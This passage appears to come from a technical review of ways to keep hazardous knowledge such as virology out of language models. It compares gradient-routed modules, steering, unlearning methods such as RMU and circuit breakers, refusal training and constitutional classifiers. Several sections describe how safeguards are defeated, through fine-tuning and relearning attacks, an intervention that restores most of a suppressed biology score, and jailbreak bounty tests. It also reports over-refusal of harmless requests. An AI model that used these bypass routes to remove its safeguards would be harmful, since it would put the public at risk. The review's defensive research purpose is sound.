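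Filtering quickly became less effective when even a few Spanish stories were left unlabelled, while SGTM got worse slowly. With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as thoroughly as a perfect filter, but its English was only about as good as the filtered model's had been after 80% of its training.

To measure how much Spanish reached the retain weights, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, SGTM trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masks. After ablation, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. The researchers call this ratio leakage, and for filtering it is 100% by definition. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and fell as models grew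 from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

These are the most impressive figures in the case for compartmentalisation, but they probably come from an easy problem. English and Spanish use mostly different words, so a model can easily route a story to the right weights. Virology shares much more of its vocabulary and reasoning with the biology a developer wants to keep.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

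The second test was closer to that situation. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They labelled each article with only its highest-scoring topic from Wikipedia's own classifier, so a good deal of biology probably remained in articles labelled as medicine or chemistry.

They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives the compute penalty, the percentage by which a developer could cut an unfiltered model's training compute and still match each model's loss. A penalty of 95% corresponds to a compute ratio of 0.05.

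| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters had negative penalties on general knowledge because the filtered models spent the same total compute on less text, and so received more training on the general articles. SGTM had a small penalty on general knowledge, which the paper reports as 5% in one place and 6% in others.

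Whether SGTM did better than filtering depends on the comparison. At any given loss on the related sciences, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filter. But the researchers used checkpoints saved during training, so they were comparing the finished SGTM model with filtered models that were only partly trained. Among the finished models, the weak filter removed nearly as much biology knowledge as SGTM and did far less damage to medicine and chemistry, so a developer who cared most about those subjects might reasonably prefer it.

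SGTM also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's representations | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
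| SGTM | 92 million |

92 million tokens is about two thirds of all the biology text in the training corpus. To check whether the SGTM model relearned biology slowly only because it was slightly worse overall, the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at a similar level of general knowledge. It took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, but it recovered faster at first, which suggests that some of the biology had been only superficially removed.

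The results are less encouraging for a developer who wants to serve vetted users from the same training run. Before ablation, when the model should still have performed well on biology, its compute penalty on the subject was already 85%. Labelled biology articles could update only the small set of forget weights, which were apparently too few to capture the subject well. Reserving more hidden units and letting biology articles update some shared weights reduced the penalty before ablation to 30%. These changes also reduced the penalty after ablation from 99% to 88%, so with SGTM, making the expert version useful makes the public version somewhat less safe.

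### One module for each subject

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) is meant to make both versions of the model good, for several subjects at once. Roland and colleagues developed it at the company AE Studio with Anthropic and published it in July 2026.

They keep a full-sized MLP, the core, in every layer and add a small extra MLP for each hazardous domain. In their main experiment, each of these modules was a tenth as wide as the core. The layer adds together the outputs of whichever parts are active:

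h = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + m₅E₅(x)

Here x is the input to the layer, E₁ is the core, E₂ to E₅ are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Many large models also contain several experts per layer, but they learn which expert to use for each token, whereas in GRAM the label on the training data determines this.

On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module, but it updates the core's shared weights only some of the time, about half in the main experiment. How often it does so affects how thoroughly the module isolates the subject. In tests on children's stories, never updating the shared weights gave a compute ratio of 0.69 on removed topics and 0.88 on kept ones. Always updating them raised the ratios to 0.89 and 1.04, so the model knew more about both the kept topics and the ones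 it was supposed to lack.

On general text, the core usually trains alone, but sometimes a random module is switched on and the two train together. Without this joint training, the core scored 0.98 on general stories by itself but only 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never learned not to interfere with ordinary text. But when a module was on for every general batch, the core came to depend on it and scored only 0.79 without one.

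With four modules, one training run gives all sixteen capability profiles. The developer can also turn a module partly on. As Roland and colleagues increased the virology module's weight from 0 to 1, virology performance rose steadily to 98% of the baseline on the compute-ratio scale, and general performance stayed level.

### GRAM compared with filtering, adapters and unlearning

The fullest published figures come from the 26-million-parameter models trained on children's stories, for which the researchers treated four topics as removable. The table shows average compute ratios. The last column shows the ratios after the researchers fine-tuned each model on a small sample of the removed topics.

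| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, separate models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering on every measure. MaxEnt preserved general ability, but fine-tuning restored nearly everything MaxEnt had appeared to remove. When the researchers increased the number of removable topics in GRAM from 4 to 20, performance on general stories and kept topics stayed roughly level, although removal became slightly less complete.

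LoRA is the strongest alternative. It freezes a finished model and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to change how the model's layers behave. Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general text only, then trained one adapter for each removable domain. This is similar to retraining a filtered copy for vetted users, but takes less compute. In the story test, LoRA had the lowest scores on removed topics, but it was clearly worse on general stories, so part of its apparent advantage may come from the model being weaker overall.

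For a more realistic test, they trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp, a relatively rare programming language, stood in for specialised code. The general text included papers in the same format as the hazardous ones, because otherwise a model might have scored well on virology just by knowing how scientific papers look.

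The comparison covered five profiles, one with no hazardous domain and four with one domain each. GRAM and LoRA both came close to filtering's results on general text, kept domains and removed domains, with a fifth of the training compute that filtering needed. Both resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, and much better than MaxEnt. The fine-tuning attack was fairly weak, using about 1.3% as much text on each domain as the model had originally seen.

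LoRA doesn't require developers to change how they pretrain the base model, so most would probably choose it if the two methods performed equally well everywhere. But when Roland and colleagues switched on all four domains together, LoRA got worse in every category, apparently because the adapters interfered with one another. GRAM was as good at virology as when only its virology module was on, even though it had never trained with all the modules active.

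The reason is unclear, but it may lie in the training procedure. In a separate test with 100-million-parameter models, replacing GRAM's modules with LoRA-style adapters, or the reverse, made little difference. The researchers also warn that their main comparison favours LoRA, because each domain had little text and the models saw it only once. Adapters may be too small to absorb a much larger body of hazardous knowledge.

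### Missing labels

The methods also differed when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so their base models learned from half of the hazardous material. GRAM trained on unlabelled text with every module active and every weight trainable, and relied on absorption to put the knowledge in the right module.

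With all four modules ablated, GRAM's compute ratio on the hazardous domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and the other two scored 0.99. This is the strongest evidence that compartmentalisation can reduce hazardous capabilities more than filtering can, and it comes from realistic scientific text rather than text in two different languages.

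The experiment still differs considerably from the problem a developer would face. The researchers removed half the labels, a very high proportion given that the best-documented blocklist caught 98% of hazardous documents on its test set. More importantly, they removed labels at random, so the labelled papers closely resembled the unlabelled ones. A real classifier tends to miss documents that look unusual, such as a forum post describing a laboratory technique in everyday language. Those may also be the documents that a module is least likely to recognise and absorb. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a question for future research.

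To get this result, they also had to shrink the core slightly and make each module about an eighth of its usual size. They tested only the profile with every module removed, so the experiment does not show how useful modules trained on partly labelled data would be to vetted users.

### Larger models and production use

Roland and colleagues repeated the main experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the general text from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens. They tested a single profile, which kept virology and removed the other three domains. GRAM and LoRA produced results close to those of filtering at every size. With all three methods, larger models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the removed domains.

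In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The compute ratio does not show this because it compares each model with a baseline that also improves with size. Safety ultimately depends on absolute capability, because a model could fall further and further behind its baseline and still become capable enough to help someone cause serious harm.

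The larger models also recovered less after fine-tuning, but the attack used the same half a million tokens for all of them. That was more than a fifth of the original text on each domain for the smallest model, but only about 0.2% for the largest. Some of the improvement is therefore probably due to the attack becoming weaker relative to the model.

These results all measure loss on text. Nobody has yet tested whether GRAM prevents a model from completing a hazardous task, and Roland and colleagues have not trained a GRAM model to follow instructions. Instruction training normally updates weights throughout a model, so it could spread a module's knowledge into the core or make the core depend on the module. The researchers say only that it might strengthen or weaken the separation.

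The method would also complicate training. Large training runs add up gradients from several small batches before each update. In GRAM, these batches may belong to different domains, so the program has to stop general text from diluting a module's updates. In one test at 200 million parameters, this correction raised the compute ratio on kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11. Most of the smaller GRAM models were trained without it. The researchers think the 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on virology because it was trained with the correction.

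Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that, as with filtering, some hazardous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate cleanly.

### Removing one source among millions

A GRAM developer has to choose a few broad subjects before training. NULLs, which Ghosal and colleagues published a month before GRAM, can handle millions of separate sources. In their main experiment, each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles was removable.

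The researchers could not give each article its own weights, so they had articles share them. Each layer of their billion-parameter model had 500 hidden units that were always active and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. For each article, a random number generator seeded with its title chose 100 sinks. Two articles therefore shared one or two sinks on average, and each sink was active for about 75,000 articles. To make the model forget an article, the provider stops using that article's combination of sinks.

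Unlike GRAM, NULLs lets all text update the shared weights. Ghosal and colleagues rely on interference to confine a fact that appears in only one article to that article's sinks. The fact initially updates both the sinks and the shared units, but every other article also changes the shared units. The sinks face much less interference, so they learn the fact first. After that, the fact causes little further change in the shared units, and any trace of it there fades. A fact that appears in many articles is reinforced repeatedly, so it stays in the shared units.

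The researchers tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions. When they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, the model lost most facts that appeared only in the original article but kept facts that other articles also mentioned. The results closely matched those of a model trained without the article. Two ordinary unlearning methods impaired recall of the shared facts about as much as recall of the unique ones.

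This precision suits a publisher who wants one article removed, but it is less useful against hazardous capabilities. Knowledge of how a virus spreads appears in many papers, so deleting one would not remove that knowledge. The developer would have to treat the whole subject as a single source, and decide to do so before training.

Ghosal and colleagues tried something similar with the seven Harry Potter books, training on them as one source alongside ordinary web text. With the books' sinks off, the model predicted their text no better than a model that had never seen it. When the researchers fine-tuned both models, the first relearned the books about as fast as the second learned them. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed an ordinary unlearning method within ten steps. NULLs did not reduce scores on four general benchmarks. As with GRAM, though, nobody has shown that the separation survives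 instruction training, and the researchers have not tried models larger than a billion parameters.

### Combining restrictions

Serving several classes of user means combining restrictions, and combined restrictions may behave differently from each one alone. Vanagas and colleagues studied this with a different mechanism, which they added to an existing open-weight model, Qwen3-1.7B. It let each of 84 places in the model's MLPs run at any of ten levels of capacity. They then searched for settings, called gates, that lowered the model's scores on one part of the WMDP test while leaving other abilities intact. To apply two gates together, they used the lower of the two levels at each place.

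Combined gates generally suppressed the hazardous subjects at least as well as single ones, but they did more damage to useful abilities. Each gate alone raised the model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss on ordinary text, by 9% to 12%, while all three together raised it by 37%. In a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, no single gate changed the average score on subjects such as philosophy and law by more than 1.6 percentage points, but the three together lowered it by about 17.

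Restrictions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a model prefers the right answer to a question by a margin of 10 points, and each of two gates reduces the margin by 6. With either gate alone, the margin is 4 and the model still answers correctly, but with both it is −2 and the model gets the question wrong. Tests of the separate gates would show no loss of accuracy, so Vanagas and colleagues conclude that such tests cannot put a useful limit on the damage a combination might do.

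The gates were weak. On questions held back from the search, the biology score started about 40 percentage points above guessing, and the biology gate lowered it by only 3.8 points. The cybersecurity gate did not lower the cybersecurity score at all. The gates also fail if someone changes the model's weights, so the researchers assume that users can only send queries.

Their mathematical argument applies to any model with parts that a provider can restrict independently, which would include GRAM. GRAM may be less vulnerable in practice, because its core is trained to work with all the modules off. But Roland and colleagues report results for only six of the sixteen profiles on the realistic data, and for none with exactly two or three modules on. A provider would need to test every profile it planned to offer.

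Access control would also need to account for users who share answers. If one user has access to virology and another has access to cybersecurity, together they have both capabilities, even though neither user's profile includes both.

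## The case for altering a trained model's internal representations

Data curation and compartmentalisation have to begin before pretraining, so a developer who discovers a hazardous capability in a finished model would have to pay for a second training run to use either. Representation engineering works on the existing model. Its supporters believe that a model represents a subject such as virology as a pattern in its activations that a developer can find and change.

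The approach also needs much less labelled data than filtering. Siddiqui and colleagues note that methods that change the weights can often remove a capability even when the developer has identified only some of the relevant data, as long as the identified examples belong to the subject.

### Activations and directions

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the methods work. Suppose the average activation at some layer is (6, 2) on virology prompts and (3, 6) on prompts about other biology. Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, −4), the direction that separates the two subjects.

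A developer can use this direction as a steering vector, v, by adding a multiple of it to the activation h while the model runs:

h′ = h + k·v

The number k sets the strength. With k = −1, the virology activation (6, 2) becomes (3, 6), which is what the later layers would normally receive for other biology.

The developer could instead project the direction out, which means subtracting however much of it the activation contains. The vector (3, −4) has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, −0.8). The virology activation extends 6 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 2 units along this direction, and subtracting those 2 units leaves (4.8, 3.6). The activation for other biology extends −3 units along it and also ends up at (4.8, 3.6), so the later layers receive the same activation for both subjects.

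Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?* that some researchers contest the hypothesis that a model represents each concept as one direction. Models also seem to represent more concepts than there are numbers in each activation, so the directions overlap, and changing one concept is likely to disturb others.

### Changing activations while the model runs

A steering vector is easy to make. The developer collects two contrasting sets of prompts, averages the model's activations for each, and takes the difference, without changing any weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that such vectors reliably change how readily a model refuses, how helpful it is and what style it writes in. But these are all tendencies, which may be much easier to shift than a body of technical knowledge is to block. Barez, Wu and colleagues also warn that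 a vector made from one dataset often works less well on related tasks, and they recommend steering as a complement to other methods.

Sparse autoencoders, which Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens, allow finer control. An autoencoder converts an activation x into a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that list:

z = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)
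x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

Here W_enc, b_enc, W_dec and b_dec are learned weights, and σ sets small values to zero. To switch off a feature that represents a topic such as viral genetics, the developer sets its entry in z to zero or below and reconstructs the activation. The reconstruction is never perfect, so developers usually add back the original error, x − x̂, to avoid losing information unrelated to the chosen feature.

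*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) applies this idea to the WMDP biology questions, changing features only under certain conditions. A developer can see which features the method changes, whereas unlearning by further training alters weights that are hard to interpret.

Barez and colleagues describe a related method, PISCES, which makes the change permanent. It finds the features associated with a concept, then the vectors in the model's MLPs that write those features into the activations. It runs each vector through the autoencoder, makes the unwanted features negative, and puts the reconstructed vector back into the model. This brought accuracy on the chosen concepts close to random guessing and preserved general ability.

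### When a prompt works better

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found that prompting a model worked much better than sparse autoencoders or LoRA adapters. In each test, the model gets an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, and is steered to include a concept such as baseball in its answer. Another model scores the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

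The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a single low score reduces it sharply. An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. This tends to lower the results for steering, because a strong push towards a concept can easily make the text incoherent.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied that the benchmark had not tested autoencoders fairly. They chose features by checking which ones were active on forum posts that users had tagged by topic, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, autoencoders came close to LoRA's score but still scored below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also suggested that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models specifically to follow instructions.

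The comparison is also less informative about hazardous capabilities, because AxBench tests whether a method can add a harmless concept when nobody is resisting. A developer wants to keep a hazardous subject out of the model's answers even when a user is trying to get it. Prompting may do worse at this because the user also writes part of the prompt. The finding still counts against steering as a general-purpose control, since anyone proposing it should at least show that it works better than a sentence of instructions.

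### RMU: scrambling activations on hazardous text

The second family of methods trains the weights so that the model produces different activations by itself. The best-known example is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy to minimise

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

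L_forget = average over hazardous tokens of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²
L_retain = average over ordinary tokens of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

M_new(t) and M_old(t) are the two models' activations for token t at one chosen layer. u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training. Multiplying u by c makes it much longer than a normal activation, and α sets the weight of the second term.

The forget term pulls every activation on hazardous text towards the same large, meaningless vector. In the two-number example, u might be (0.6, 0.8) and c might be 20, giving a target of (12, 16). The virology activation (6, 2) starts at a squared distance of 6² + 14² = 232 from the target, and training reduces that distance. The retain term starts at zero because the two models are identical at first, and it grows if the new model's activations on ordinary text drift from the old model's.

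For biology, the hazardous text came from the papers behind the WMDP questions, and the ordinary text came from Wikipedia. Only three layers change, which saves memory. These were the published scores, with guessing at 25% on all three tests:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
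| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

This was a large advance in 2024. The best of three earlier methods that the team tried on Zephyr-7B left the biology score at 43.8% and cut MMLU by about seven points. RMU had only a small effect on the overall MMLU score, and college biology held up, but scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. The team was less sure that the benefit of unlearning chemistry would justify the loss, so it did not try.

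*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that RMU, which pushes activations towards a random vector, lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it generates and so leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. The paper also finds that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers, and proposes an adaptive version that works in most layers without extra computation.

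### Circuit breakers

RMU needs a well-chosen value of c, and a random vector is a somewhat arbitrary target. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead trained the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resembled the original ones:

L_reroute = max(0, cos(r_old, r_new))
L_retain = ‖r_old − r_new‖

r_old and r_new are the original and retrained models' representations of the same text. The cosine measures how similar two vectors' directions are, from 1 if they point the same way, through 0 if they are at right angles, to −1 if they are opposite. The activations (6, 2) and (3, 6) have a cosine of about 0.71, so changing the first to the second would still leave much of the original signal. Changing (6, 2) to (−2, 6) would bring the cosine to zero. The maximum stops training from pushing the vectors further apart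 once they are at right angles.

The rerouting term applies to harmful text, and the retain term applies to ordinary conversations and, for a model that already refuses, to examples of refusals. Training begins with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both terms. In this setting, the researchers could not get training to work properly with RMU's fixed random target.

Altering the internal representations of Mistral 7B cut its average rate of compliance with harmful requests from 76.7% to 9.8%. For Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Both averages cover ten test conditions, nine of which included an attempt to get round the safeguards. General ability fell by less than 1%, but the Llama model refused more harmless requests than before, 6.2% compared with 2.2%.

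*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon found that the original tests may have overestimated the robustness of circuit breakers. Those tests also covered harmful requests of all kinds, so they show that a model became less willing or able to produce harmful text in conversation, but are much weaker evidence of whether it still held hazardous technical knowledge.

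### Why the knowledge usually survives

Steering and feature clamping leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the intervention and get the capability back.

RMU changes weights, but Li and colleagues acknowledged that, because it alters only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They had some evidence of a deeper effect, since simple classifiers trained to read the answers to WMDP questions directly from the model's activations did only slightly better than guessing.

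*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from a 2024 training programme for safety researchers, found that both accounts were partly right. RMU mostly works by adding a large junk signal inside the model whenever a hazardous subject comes up. A simple intervention restored about 71% of the lost biology score and 45% of the lost cybersecurity score. Based on the published figures for Zephyr-7B, that would bring the biology score back to around 54%. The note suggests that the rest did not return because neurons that once helped with the subject now produce the junk signal instead, but early tests of this explanation were inconclusive.

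One of RMU's creators said in a comment on the note that the original paper focused mainly on hosted models. Suppression may be good enough in that setting.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) offers a broader explanation of why unlearning fails. A model handles hazardous biology partly with representations it also uses for harmless subjects. Most unlearning methods damage these shared representations, which lowers the model's score on hazardous topics, but further training quickly repairs them. This would explain why training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, and why, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), ten unrelated examples restored most of what RMU had suppressed.

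### Unlearning designed to survive retraining

Several newer methods try to make the change last. Some, such as tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR), simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the model so that the simulated attack fails. This takes a lot of computing because every step of the defence includes some steps of the simulated attack.

Sharpness-aware methods use a cheaper approximation. They look for weights θ that solve

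min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ)

where L_forget is low when the model has forgotten the subject, and δ is any change to the weights up to size ρ. The inner maximum finds the small change that would bring back the most knowledge, and the outer minimum makes forgetting hold even then. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that adding this to NPO, an unlearning method, matched TAR's robustness at a much lower cost. The guarantee covers only changes up to size ρ, though, and an attacker can keep training until the weights have moved further.

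*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a similar method, "immunisation", to NPO. NPO alone reduced Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biology questions to about 26%, but relearning from 60 examples raised it back to 63%, almost exactly the original model's score. With immunisation added, the score after the same relearning was 36%.

Before each unlearning update, CIR identifies the representations that are common across the training text and excludes them, so the update affects only what is specific to the hazardous facts. The CIR paper reports that the method is over 30 times more robust than earlier ones and disrupts the model's general performance a thirtieth as much.

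Earlier methods had a poor record. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which relearning attacks reached recovery rates above 88%, which suggests the methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. If the newer results hold up, they cast serious doubt on the view that developers cannot reliably remove knowledge after pretraining.

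There are good reasons to wait for outside tests before relying on these defences. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples or more. When other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best resist only several hundred steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on hazardous biology and found that none prevented relearning once the attacks were thorough enough. Filtering training data still has the better record, and Glarou and Jaggi found it harder to undo than unlearning after pretraining.

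Making a method resistant to relearning can also damage the model's other capabilities. *SAUL* (2026) compares several methods on Zephyr-7B, each tuned until the model's scores on hazardous questions were close to guessing. The original model scored 58% on MMLU. Most methods left that score at about 54%, but one built to resist relearning reduced it to 41%.

The training data is another difficulty. The CIR paper says that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would mean unlearning orders of magnitude more facts than it tested, and that existing collections of hazardous text contain mostly harmless material. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) suggests that the standard hazardous and harmless collections may differ in so many irrelevant ways that a method can learn to tell them apart without forgetting the subject. It instead uses versions of both collections that a model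 has turned into questions and answers. To make unlearning robust, the paper uses distillation, training a new model to imitate one that has already been through unlearning. The new model may never pick up what its teacher no longer shows. But the developer has to repeat a substantial amount of training, which gives up part of the advantage of altering an already trained model.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

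Filtering training data may still be the better way to keep knowledge out of the weights, but it has no effect on text that a user or search tool supplies. Representation methods can help because they respond to the subject the model is processing, whatever the source of the information. For example, RMU's forget term applies to the activations a model produces while reading hazardous papers, so training directly disrupts its ability to read them. This is probably why adding circuit breaking stopped O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model from using the abstracts in its prompt.

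Zou and colleagues gave a model altered with circuit breakers the opening of a harmful answer and compared its activations with those of the original model. The activations began to differ sharply at the tenth layer, one of the two layers the method targeted, before the altered model had generated any text. They also gave 100 harmful requests, in areas such as cybercrime and fraud, to models that can act through software tools. Circuit breakers reduced harmful actions by more than 80%, even when the test forced the model to begin calling a tool. Such models routinely bring in outside text, so a control on what they can do with it may matter more than it does for a simple chatbot.

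The same sensitivity causes false alarms. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) finds that a single word from the forget domain can make a model trained with RMU or its variants misbehave on an otherwise harmless question. A student who mentions a virus in passing might get a nonsensical answer. The paper proposes adding random noise during training to reduce the problem. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations regardless of the features they contain, and proposes a more selective version.

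A hosted provider could also use these methods to give some users capabilities it withholds from others, without a second pretraining run. Zou and colleagues trained their circuit breakers as a LoRA adapter, so a provider could in principle run the model with the adapter for the public and without it for approved virologists. It could leave out a steering vector just as easily.

Developers of open-weight models have the most to gain from a safeguard inside the model, because they can't monitor what people put in the prompt. But fine-tuning removed the circuit breakers that had protected the filtered model, and Casper and colleagues report that nobody has yet built a safeguard that both protects against information supplied in the prompt and resists tampering.

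## The case for controlling what the model says

The provider of a hosted model handles every conversation on its own servers, so it can leave hazardous knowledge in the weights and decide which answers to let through. Supporters of output-level methods argue that this knowledge can cause harm only through what the model says or does with software tools, so the provider should control those outputs.

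The provider also knows more about the situation at that stage. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. A provider can use the rest of the conversation and whatever it knows about the user to decide request by request instead of once for everybody. It can also block an answer that draws on text somebody pasted into the prompt.

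Developers can also change the rules quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless biology questions in one test on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing nearly all the hazardous ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), a report from the biosecurity group that runs the test, attributes the change to the safeguards around the model. If Anthropic had limited the model by filtering its training data, the same correction would have required more training.

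### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training often has two steps. The developer first shows the model hazardous requests paired with refusals, and the model learns to predict the refusals as it would any other text. Then people, or another model, compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. Nobody can rate every reply, so the developer trains a reward model to predict these judgements. A common version gives each reply a score r and estimates the probability that raters will prefer reply A to reply B:

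P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives a refusal a score of 2 and a detailed answer to a dangerous question a score of 0, it predicts that raters will prefer the refusal 88% of the time. Training then adjusts the main model to write replies that score highly.

Siddiqui and colleagues describe several weaknesses. The developer has to know in advance which behaviours the model should refuse, and then rely on the model to generalise from the examples. The model may generalise too far and refuse harmless requests. The reward model may misjudge subjects that its examples did not cover, and the main model can learn to exploit those mistakes.

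Refusal can also vary between versions of one model. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it gave outside testers a version with the biology filters switched off, so any refusal came from the model's training alone. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that this version refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks on DNA orders, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. All the versions with the filters on blocked every request.

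SecureBio concludes that both layers matter, because an attacker might get past the filters and a provider might turn them off for trusted users. The same tests show how much knowledge these layers hold back. With the biology filters off, the model scored about 61% on a virology test, compared with 21.6% for human experts.

### From a written policy to a filter

A filter is a separate classifier that reads the user's request, the model's reply or both, and blocks anything it labels hazardous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes in detail how Anthropic built one.

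The classifier's developers began with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed categories included explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines, and the forbidden ones included acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed categories teach the classifier where the boundary lies. Without them, it might learn to block anything that mentions chemistry.

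A language model without refusal training then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. The researchers had another model remove accidental refusals. They translated and reworded the examples for variety, and had a model invent new attempts to get round the safeguards. They added harmless conversations from contractors, then fine-tuned two smaller language models on all of it, one to read requests and one to read replies. To cover a new threat, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples.

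Users expect to see a reply as the model writes it, so the output classifier cannot wait until the end. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. Training minimises

L = λ·L_next + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it is not, and p_t is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log(p_t) for a harmful reply and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so the loss is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which the researchers kept to stabilise training, and λ is its weight.

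In use, the system stops the reply as soon as the estimate p_t passes a threshold. Since it cannot restart a reply it has stopped, the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. The researchers therefore gradually replaced p_t with that maximum during training.

### What the first classifiers stopped

Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce something its safeguards should prevent, and a universal one works on the great majority of questions in a subject. They argue that a novice trying to make a weapon needs accurate answers at many successive steps and cannot easily tell when an answer is wrong.

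They illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the attacker needs a detailed answer at all ten steps, the chance of success is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. That figure assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't retry a question or look up the answer elsewhere, so it probably overstates the defence's strength.

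The best-known result comes from a test of a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of them found a single method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it impractical to deploy.

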